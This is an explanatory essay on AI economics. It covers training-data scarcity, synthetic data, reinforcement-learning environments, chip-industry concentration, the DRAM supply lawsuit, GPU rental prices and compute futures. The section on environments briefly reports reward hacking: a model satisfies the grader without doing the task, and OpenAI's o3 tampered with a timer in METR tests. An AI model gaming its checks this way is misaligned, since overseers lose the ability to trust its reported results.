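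Later work suggests that the values of the other constants are specific to each experiment. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits to the same Wikipedia text that give A a value of 239 under one experimental design and 4.3 million under another. *Skaling* (2026) presents a modified formula that more than halves the error in extrapolating to larger amounts of text on one large set of training runs.

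With those cautions, the corrected formula gives the Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a loss of 1.974, the sum of terms of 1.817, 0.082 and 0.075. Twice as much text would lower the loss to 1.957. Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability, so developers still want the extra text, but each improvement takes twice as much text as the last. At 300 trillion tokens, the data term would fall from 0.075 to about 0.011. A developer who had reached that point could still build bigger models on the same text, which Epoch AI estimates would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains flattened out. The formula therefore suggests that running out of text would slow progress gradually, though 300 trillion tokens is 600 times more than any of the models behind the formula trained on.

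### Models that train on their own output

Synthetic data looks like the obvious substitute for human-written text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or tens of trillions a year. The best-known warning against using such text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate a dataset of the same size. They then trained a new copy of OPT-125m on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

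Training on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity (another form of the loss, so lower is again better) from 115 to 34. In generations trained only on their predecessor's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The ninth generation answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. This happens because a sample of text under-represents rare things. If one sentence in a million mentions a certain beetle, a model's output may well omit it, and the next model then has no way to learn that the beetle exists. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every generation, the damage was minor.

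Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the experiment threw away the real data at each step, which no developer would do. They compared replacing the data with adding to it, and worked out the simplest case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy points, exactly. Call the first model's error e. If each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, it inherits the old error and adds a fresh one of the same size, so after n generations the error is n × e. If each model trains on everything so far, the fresh error counts for only a half in the second generation and a third in the third, and squared errors add up as

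e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

That sum never exceeds 1.645, however many generations follow. The researchers saw the same pattern in language models of 9 million to 126 million weights trained on short children's stories, and in models that generate molecules and faces. The loss climbed with replacement and stayed roughly level with accumulation.

The reply is convincing about collapse, but it has limits. When data accumulates, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first, so avoiding collapse takes more compute. The models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as "real" data. A level loss also means only that the models did not get worse. To get past a shortage of text, synthetic data has to make models better than the real text alone would.

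### Rewriting the web

The best evidence that model-written text can extend the supply of training data comes from experiments in which a model rewrites existing pages. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-weight model paraphrase web pages in several styles, such as an encyclopaedia entry or questions and answers. Small models trained on an even mix of originals and paraphrases reached the same quality about three times faster than models trained only on the originals. In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, Moonshot compared rewriting with repetition. A model trained on the same Wikipedia text ten times answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites answered 28.9%.

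The data company DatologyAI reported in 2025 that a model with 3 billion weights, trained on its rewritten web text, beat a model with 8 billion weights trained on the same number of tokens from an older synthetic collection. DatologyAI sells this service, so it had a reason to present the result favorably.

If a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens, ten trillion tokens of paraphrased web text would cost only about $1 million. But a paraphrase contains hardly any facts that the original lacked, so rewriting helps a model learn what is already on the web more than it adds new information.

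In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much such refining has mattered. They trained small models on combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the data gain came from wider scraping and better filtering. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less, because they have room to absorb poor text along with good text. They did not test whether synthetic data can stretch a fixed supply of text.

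### Whether pretraining stalled

For a while Sutskever seemed to be right. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period, during which Sutskever gave his talk, came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

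Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, estimate that it fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. This is hard to reconcile with a shortage of text, since the internet's growth did not speed up sevenfold in 2026.

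The chart shows loss on a small sample of OpenAI's own computer code, so adding more code to the training mix could lower the figure without helping with other kinds of text. The jump may also have a mundane cause. A LessWrong commenter argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed for two years to get larger pretraining runs to work, then applied two years of research at once. But that explanation also weakens the forecast, because it attributes the flat stretch to engineering rather than a shortage of text.

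Compute figures also suggest that AI developers haven't run out of text. Epoch AI estimates that a training run large enough to exhaust the web would take about 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the usable stock. If Anthropic used a hundred times as many tokens per weight, the same amount of compute would use 180 trillion tokens, which is still less than the usable stock. Developers don't publish how much text they use, and Epoch AI's central date for running out is still two years off, so nobody outside the labs can rule out that some of them are getting close. But so far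 a shortage of text hasn't stopped anyone from building better models.

### Tasks that a program can mark

Between 2024 and 2026 the main substitute for more text was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Developers now buy and sell training environments for this, which are software workspaces that each contain a task and a program that scores the outcome.

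Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a spreadsheet program. The environment holds a copy of the code, tools for editing and running it, and a set of tests that fail because of the bug. The model makes 100 attempts, and the tests pass on 12 of them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the choices in those 12 attempts more likely, and the model tries again. Nobody has to write the solution, and the successful attempts are training examples that did not exist on the internet.

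In January 2025, DeepSeek gave the clearest demonstration that a model can improve without worked solutions written by people. Its researchers took the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it only on maths, coding and similar problems with checkable answers. The model's score on a hard American high-school maths contest rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Gains like these don't show up in pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection to using loss alone in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's chart. According to figures from that post tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their scores on an index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, had a lower loss than o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, but scored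 137 against o3's 149. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index of abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning.

The later stages of training were also cheap at first. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on them. With newer techniques, the same $2 million could bring a model pretrained for $20 million up to GPT-4.5's overall performance. Developers responded by spending more on these stages. xAI said in July 2025 that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had taken about as much compute as pretraining. Attempts at long tasks are expensive because the model may work for hours to produce a single pass or fail.

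### What environments and experts cost

Somebody who knows what a good answer looks like has to write the marking program. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Mechanize, a start-up that builds these environments, was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and bankers to write and grade tasks, said it paid them about $85 an hour on average, and investors valued it at $10 billion.

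The boom has continued. Yao (2026) reports in China's Science and Technology Daily (*大模型竞争进入下半场*) that Snorkel AI, which sells finished training datasets, had tripled its valuation in a year to over $3.5 billion while its revenue grew 18-fold. Yao's example of its method is a system that finds patients with one type of breast cancer at an American cancer centre. Specialists wrote eight rules for reading medical records, a program applied the rules to produce labels in bulk, and the specialists checked the results against 3,200 records they had labelled by hand. The finished model was right 93% of the time. Writing rules and checking a sample takes specialists far less time than labelling every record.

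Robotics firms manufacture data too. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project that turned about 1,900 hours of film from head height into more than 18,000 hours of training data that robots can use.

The method fails where a program can't tell good work from bad. Tests can show that code runs, and a proof checker can show that a proof holds, but no comparable program can grade a business strategy or a difficult conversation with a patient. Developers then rely on human graders, who are slow, or on other models, which miss the same errors. Even with an automatic grader, a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, it tampered with the timer in some attempts. Much of what buyers of environments pay for is the work of closing such loopholes.

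### Whether owners of text collect rents

Some owners of good text are being paid for it, but they are not getting rich, as they should be if it were scarce in the way that oil is. In 2024 OpenAI signed a five-year agreement with News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper valued the deal at more than $250 million. Reddit told investors that its data licences were worth $203 million in total. These sums are useful to the sellers, but News Corp's deal comes to about $50 million a year, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the $670 billion that America's biggest technology companies were due to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

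The largest payment to authors so far was a penalty for piracy. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over some 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could legally buy printed copies, cut them up and scan them. Under that ruling a developer need only buy one copy of a book, so the owner gets the price of that copy and no rent. Other courts may decide differently. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same district wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many cases, because it could flood the market with competing text.

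Owners have more power over text that isn't yet on the open web, or that changes daily. Lorica writes that publishers are increasingly setting rules about which AI products may use their work and how. A newspaper can charge for this morning's news as long as chatbots need to answer questions about it. But this is a subscription business, and a rival can usually supply the same facts.

### Who gains when data is manufactured

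Spending by AI labs is a good test of Epoch AI's forecast. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that the top labs spent far more on compute than on data, and it expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It hasn't reversed. Even if every leading lab had a billion-dollar budget for training environments, the total would be a small fraction of what they spend on chips.

Makers of environments and expert data are the closest equivalent to new oil companies, but their position looks weak. Several firms compete to supply the same few customers, who can hire the same doctors and engineers directly. Building an environment is mostly programming, which models do better each year, so the price of simple ones should fall. Rare expertise may hold its price longer, but then much of the money will go to the experts as wages. A company whose product shows it whether work succeeded, as a popular coding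 tool does, can collect good tasks as a by-product and may keep an advantage.

Otherwise the gains go mainly to whoever has the most compute. Web text was free, and a model could learn from it in one pass. A rewritten page has to be generated by one model before another can train on it, and a reinforcement-learning task may need hundreds of attempts, most of which fail. A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many attempts. Manufactured data therefore replaces a shortage that every lab would have shared with one that most affects labs with few chips.

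## Whether the chip industry can act like OPEC

If the gains from AI go mainly to whoever has the most compute, chipmakers could end up in the position of the oil exporters. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and in 2026 buyers could not get enough of them. The cartel prediction is that these companies could also agree to hold back output and push up the price, as OPEC tries to do.

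### How an oil cartel works

The members of a cartel agree on a total output below what they would otherwise sell and divide it into quotas. Suppose ten countries each pump 1 million barrels a day at a cost of $20 a barrel and sell them for $70. Their combined profit is $500 million a day. If they all cut output by a tenth and the price rises to $90, their profit rises to $630 million a day.

Each country then has a reason to cheat. A country that keeps to its quota earns $63 million a day. If it secretly pumps its old amount and the price slips to $88, it earns $68 million, at the expense of the other nine. If all ten cheat, the price returns to $70 and each earns $50 million. A cartel therefore needs a way to punish cheats. In oil, this depends on spare capacity, meaning wells that a producer keeps idle but can open within weeks. Saudi Arabia has most of it. In 1985, after years of cutting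 its own output while other members cheated, Saudi Arabia raised production, and the price fell by more than half within months.

OPEC had no formal quotas until 1982, so quotas can't explain the price rises of the 1970s. Its members have rarely kept to them since. In *OPEC at 60* (2020), the political scientist Jeff Colgan described OPEC as "primarily a political club" that "fails economically as a cartel". He had already tested this on several decades of data. Between 1982 and 2009, OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed 96% of the time, and its nine main members exceeded theirs by 10% on average. Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in those members' output. Countries that joined OPEC increased output about as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before.

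Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that members' cheating on quotas proves little, because OPEC can set quotas low, expecting members to exceed them. He was more persuaded by the weak link between quotas and output. Colgan does not deny that Saudi Arabia alone may have some power over the price. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, put OPEC's share of world crude at about 40% and Saudi Arabia's at about 13%. It also noted that a large cut by OPEC and its allies in late 2022 had no obvious effect, since oil had fallen to around $75 by the following May. The price might have fallen further without the cut. Even so, a forecast that chip companies will act like OPEC assumes a much more effective cartel than OPEC has been.

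### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs a chip, and TSMC prints its circuits in many layers on discs of silicon called wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, which ASML's machines make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each machine costs around $200 million or more. TSMC then cuts up the wafer and mounts the working chips beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. It holds the model's weights, which the chip has to read again for every token, so slow memory leaves the chip idle much of the time. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in large amounts.

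The table compares the four steps. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000.

| Step | Main firms | Share | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | All | About 53% (2025) |
| Making the most advanced logic chips | TSMC | About 90% | About 60% (2025) |
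| DRAM, including HBM | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Over 91% of revenue (autumn 2025) | Micron: below zero in early 2023, 56% in late 2025 |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI computing power | 74.8% (autumn 2026) |

Nvidia's share depends on what one counts. IAPS's figure of 80–95% is a share of the market for AI chips, and Google, Nvidia's main rival in design, has mostly rented out its chips instead of selling them. The lower figure, from Epoch AI's estimates as summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), is a share of the total computing power of all AI chips. Google's and Amazon's chips provide most of the computing power that Nvidia's don't.

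Each of the four steps is more concentrated than oil, but a cartel covering all of them would make little sense. OPEC's members sell the same product, so when one of them cuts output, the others gain from the higher price. ASML, TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia sell different things that are all needed to make a finished product. If one of them cuts output or raises its price, the others sell less or earn less on each sale. An agreement to restrict output could be profitable only within a single step, and memory is the only step in which several firms of similar size sell nearly the same thing.

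### Earning by holding back and earning by staying ahead

A cartel collects rent because its members sell less than they could, whereas a firm with better technology can collect rent while selling as much as it can make, because buyers have no equally good alternative. If a rival's chip does 100 units of work and costs $10,000, a buyer might pay up to $30,000 for a chip that does 300. When the rival's next chip does 200 units for the same price, the 300-unit chip is worth only $15,000, and its maker has to release a still better chip to get back to the old price.

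Nvidia's rents look like the second kind. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that by January 2026 most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from a newer chip, the B300, and less than 10% from the H100, its flagship in 2023. The next generation, Vera Rubin, earned $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A one-gigawatt data centre brings Nvidia about $40 billion if it uses Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion with the previous generation, partly because Nvidia now sells more of the equipment around the chip. Nvidia says Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt, but that is probably true only for the kinds of work that suit it best.

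Output is the clearest test of whether the chip industry can act like OPEC. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. World oil production grows by around 1% a year. Computing power grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, which Epoch AI attributes to the surge in building after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. It found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

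Chipmakers could be restricting output even as it grows quickly, since it might otherwise have grown faster. But buyers seem to be getting more computing power for their money. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026. If the computing power it sold grew 2.5-fold, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for all chips, its customers paid about a sixth less per unit of computing power than a year before.

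Nvidia also behaves like a company short of parts. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next financial year, but supply would limit growth to about 70%. By November Nvidia had raised this forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in July, as Manufacturing Dive reported, and to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company trying to keep chips scarce would not commit to buying so many parts. However, rivals cannot use the TSMC production lines and memory that Nvidia books in advance, so these orders may protect its position as well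 as raise its output.

A seller can also keep prices high by increasing demand. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs, promises some data-centre operators a minimum revenue so that lenders will finance them, and expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from labs that it supports with its own balance sheet. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) reports an accusation that Nvidia financed its customers to keep prices high during an oversupply, and says that many data-centre GPUs are unused in warehouses. Nvidia replies that the labs' demand is real and that every cloud company it supplies is using its chips fully. If the accusation is right, the shortage would shrink if Nvidia stopped supporting its customers financially. Even then, Nvidia would be acting alone to sell more chips, rather than restricting sales to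 raise prices as a cartel does.

### The memory makers

Memory is the part of the industry where a cartel has certainly existed. Between 1998 and 2002, the leading DRAM makers agreed on the prices they charged computer manufacturers. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and paid fines of more than $730 million, and several managers went to prison. Micron cooperated with investigators in return for leniency and did not plead guilty, although TechSpot says it did. OPEC's members have not faced the same risk of prosecution, because they are governments and American courts have refused to try them for fixing prices.

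Later accusations failed, including a 2018 lawsuit in which buyers accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2022. Competitors in a concentrated market may lawfully watch each other and make the same move, as long as they don't agree to do so. James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, notes that federal courts have twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts.

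A memory shortage followed in 2026. DRAM prices have more than quintupled since 2025, according to TechSpot, and most experts expect demand to exceed supply through much of 2027 or longer. One explanation involves no collusion. In 2022 demand for phones and computers fell, prices collapsed, and the memory makers cut production because they were selling at a loss. AI companies then began to buy large quantities of HBM, which needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data. A company that moves 30 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM makes 30% less ordinary DRAM and gets only as much HBM capacity as 10 wafers of ordinary DRAM would have provided. New factories take years to build, so prices rise until some buyers give up.

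In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses in five American states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging a conspiracy to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. They say prices rose 697% in 18 months and none of the three companies expanded ordinary production much in response. The companies replied that the plaintiffs were recycling claims an appeals court had already rejected, according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026). On November 14 Judge Noël Wise let the case go ahead, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). At this stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, and nobody has proved them.

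Wise agreed with the companies that the move to HBM was not suspicious by itself, since HBM was more profitable. She gave more weight to what happened around it:

- All three companies signed long contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to large buyers of ordinary DRAM.
- Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand, at a time of record prices.
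- Samsung and Micron allegedly delayed or halted new DRAM factories.
- All three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4, an older type of memory that many buyers still used.
- In January 2026 all three allegedly began asking customers nearly identical questions about how they planned to use the memory they ordered.

She thought the questionnaires were strong evidence of a conspiracy. The companies had attributed them to booming demand from AI, and she answered that the boom had started years earlier. But the steepest price rises began only in late 2025, which weakens her answer. When a product runs short, customers tend to order more than they need, and a supplier that wants to stop hoarding will ask what the orders are for. Three companies asking almost the same questions at almost the same time is harder to explain without an agreement, though one may have got another's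 form from a shared customer and copied it.

On the factories, Wise cited an old ruling about oil companies, in which the appeals court observed that "Changes in refinery capacity are not readily reversible." A memory factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a decision not to build one is also hard to reverse. A company that lost money in the last glut has good reason to hesitate, but it may also worry that its rivals will build first and take its customers. The plaintiffs' case is strongest if all three companies could see this danger and still chose not to build.

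Most of the price rise probably comes from demand and slow construction. Each company had its own reason to move to HBM, which was more profitable at the time. All three have announced new factories that should open from 2027 on, and the DRAM industry often swings between shortage and glut. The lawsuit could still show that the companies made the shortage worse. That finding would mainly concern the memory in phones and computers, because the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of restricting HBM. A worse shortage of ordinary DRAM would still affect AI developers indirectly, since a memory maker that can earn more from ordinary DRAM will charge more for HBM too.

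### What rival chips have done to Nvidia's margins

High profits should attract competitors. Google has trained its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and by late 2025 had built a cluster of nearly half a million of them for Anthropic. Huawei sells its chips mostly in China, where American export controls shut out Nvidia's best products. Nvidia now assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in its forecasts, so Huawei's sales there take little from Nvidia's expected earnings.

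None of this has visibly reduced Nvidia's gross margin, which was 74.6% in the autumn quarter of 2024 and 73.4% in the same quarter of 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). In November 2026 Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8% and revenue twice as high as a year earlier.

The memory makers have had more effect. Kress told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, and that its margin would fall from 75% in the summer to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in that quarter, so the fall is worth about $4.5 billion, most of which goes to its suppliers. It expects the margin to recover to 72–73% in the following year, after it raises its prices. In 1984 Skornia wondered whether the profits from chips would go to their makers or to the companies that built computers out of them. For now Nvidia keeps most of the profit, but its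 share depends on which part is scarcest.

Competition may be doing little to lower Nvidia's prices because rival chips depend on the same scarce supplies. TSMC makes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, and all of them need high-bandwidth memory. A better TPU therefore gives Google more of TSMC's output without adding much to the total number of AI chips. Amazon has its own chips but still agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. As long as buyers will take every chip on offer, a new competitor can sell all it makes without cutting prices. Nvidia's margin will be a better test of competition once supply catches up and Google and Amazon can respond to a price rise by making more of their own chips.

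### Slow factories and single suppliers

The comparison with oil is right about concentration, because TSMC and ASML each hold a far larger share of their markets than OPEC's members together hold of crude oil. Either company could restrict supply without a cartel, but both have reasons not to. High prices at TSMC would give its customers a reason to pay for better factories at Samsung or Intel, and ASML's income depends on chip makers building more factories. Governments are more likely than companies to restrict supply on purpose, and the United States already does so with export controls.

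The comparison is also right that supply responds slowly. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, estimates that TSMC needs about 24 months to expand its capacity and that a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months. A chip shortage is harder to end quickly than an oil shortage. Saudi Arabia can open idle wells within weeks, and American shale drillers can bring new wells into production in about six months. The chip industry has no comparable reserve, because its most advanced factories already run close to full capacity. Without spare capacity, a memory maker cannot quickly punish a partner that cheats on an agreement during a shortage, but the partner cannot cheat by much either, because it would have to build a factory first. A memory cartel is therefore easiest to hold together during a shortage, which is also when a court would find it hardest to tell whether one exists.

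## Renting GPUs and the plan to trade compute like oil

The rental price of a GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, is the nearest thing AI has to oil's public price. It shows what owners of compute earn and how close compute has come to being a commodity. AI developers can buy chips, but many rent them. Some rent from big cloud companies such as Amazon. Others use neoclouds, smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius that buy Nvidia chips, often with borrowed money, and lease them out.

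### The price of an H100 from 2023 to 2026

Customers can rent GPUs on demand with no commitment, sign a contract for three months to three years or more, or, if they are large AI labs, take a whole cluster for four or five years. Most of the money is in the contracts, and the parties negotiate those prices in private. To find out what customers pay, the research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, as it explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis also sells its price data and helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has an interest in an active market.

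The table gives H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column covers the middle half of the surveyed prices. The composite index combines survey answers with providers' posted prices and gives most weight to the big clouds.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – |
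| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| Spring 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 4.77 |
| Late 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| Spring 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – |

After the shortage of 2023, prices fell for two years as more chips arrived. The one-year price reached a low of about $1.70 in October 2025, then rose almost 40%, to $2.35, by March 2026. Most people in the market had expected it to keep falling, because Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell (the B200 and B300), does the same work more cheaply.

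SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise to AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot. Anthropic, whose coding agent was the most visible example, nearly tripled its annualised revenue in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. Supply also tightened. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, by more than their own costs had risen, and some neoclouds delayed or dropped new data centres. AI labs renewed their leases on old H100s, so those chips did not return to the market. By March, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

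The April price was still below that of 2023, and the typical one-year contract had only climbed back to its price of spring 2024. The Center for a New American Security found that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, which may be true of some rentals but not of the typical one-year contract.

The latest prices come from other indexes and don't continue the contract series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed neocloud rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in a month, while the median advertised price was $3.53. On November 28, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave rental prices of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, without naming the index.

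Those figures for the newer chips are hard to believe as market-wide prices. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it is odd that it would cost more than twice as much. In SemiAnalysis' composite, the H100 is $2.82 and the B200 is $3.68, a gap of only 30%. The higher figures may come from a few customers who needed chips at short notice, like those SemiAnalysis saw competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200. Two people comparing the same chips in 2026 could therefore disagree widely about how much a new one was worth, which rarely happens with oil.

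### CME's plan for compute futures

Several companies want to give compute a proper market price. In May 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced contracts based on rental indexes from Silicon Data, a firm that publishes GPU prices. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, said that "compute is the new oil of the 21st century."

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one futures contract that would track the H100 and another that would track the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, equal to one chip running non-stop for an average month. The contracts are cash-settled, so nobody has to deliver chip time.

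Suppose a start-up rents 100 H100s from month to month and wants to fix its costs for next June. It buys 100 June contracts at $2.95. If the index has risen to $3.50 by the end of June, the start-up pays about 55 cents more per hour for each chip, but its futures gain 55 cents on each of 73,000 hours, or $40,150. If the index falls to $2.40, the start-up loses $40,150 on the futures and saves about the same amount on its chips. A data-centre owner worried about falling prices would sell contracts instead.

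Lenders might like compute futures even more than start-ups would. A neocloud with a five-year lease to a large customer can borrow cheaply, because the lease covers the loan. One with many small customers lacks that guarantee, but futures could provide part of it. Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, argues in Kutler (2026), *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*, that such contracts would cut the cost of capital. DRW backs Silicon Data, so he has a stake in the plan, but oil drillers have long used futures in this way. Cheaper borrowing would lead to more data centres and, in time, lower rental prices, which would reduce the economic rents of compute owners.

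Oil's history suggests something similar. CME plans to list compute futures on NYMEX, the exchange that started crude oil futures in 1983. Until then, producers had largely announced the price of oil. By the late 1980s, OPEC had given up its official prices and followed the market. New oil from the North Sea and Alaska contributed more to this change than futures did. Still, oil became easier to trade in the same years that its owners lost control of its price, so it is a little strange that people who want a liquid market in compute call it "the new oil".

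CME wanted trading to begin on October 5, 2026. But on August 19 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, asked for public comment on compute contracts in general, according to Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026). The law firm Willkie notes in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026) that the request proposed no new rules and asked what an exchange should consider before listing such a product. Duffy complained about the long review, since the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar, as Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, was open to the idea. Kutler quotes him as saying that a new "gold standard" commodity market would power the intelligence economy.

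CME missed its October date, as The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* had reported it would. The CFTC extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues", according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). The agency has 45 days to review a product of this kind and can add 45 more, according to Argus Media, which was writing about another CME contract. November 9 is 90 days after CME published its launch plans on August 11. On October 23, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By the end of October, the CFTC had more than 100 responses to its questions, Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

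Approval would be only a start, because many new futures contracts fail when too few people trade them.

### Why compute is closer to electricity than to oil

Traders can price oil futures partly by arithmetic because oil can be stored. Suppose a barrel costs $70 today, storing it for a year costs $6, and interest on the $70 comes to $3.50. Buying a barrel now and holding it for a year then costs $79.50. If the one-year futures price were $85, a trader could borrow $70, buy a barrel, store it, sell a futures contract and make $5.50 with almost no risk. Enough traders would do this to push today's price up and the futures price down until the profit was gone. As long as storage space is available, the futures price can't rise far above today's price plus the cost of storage and interest.

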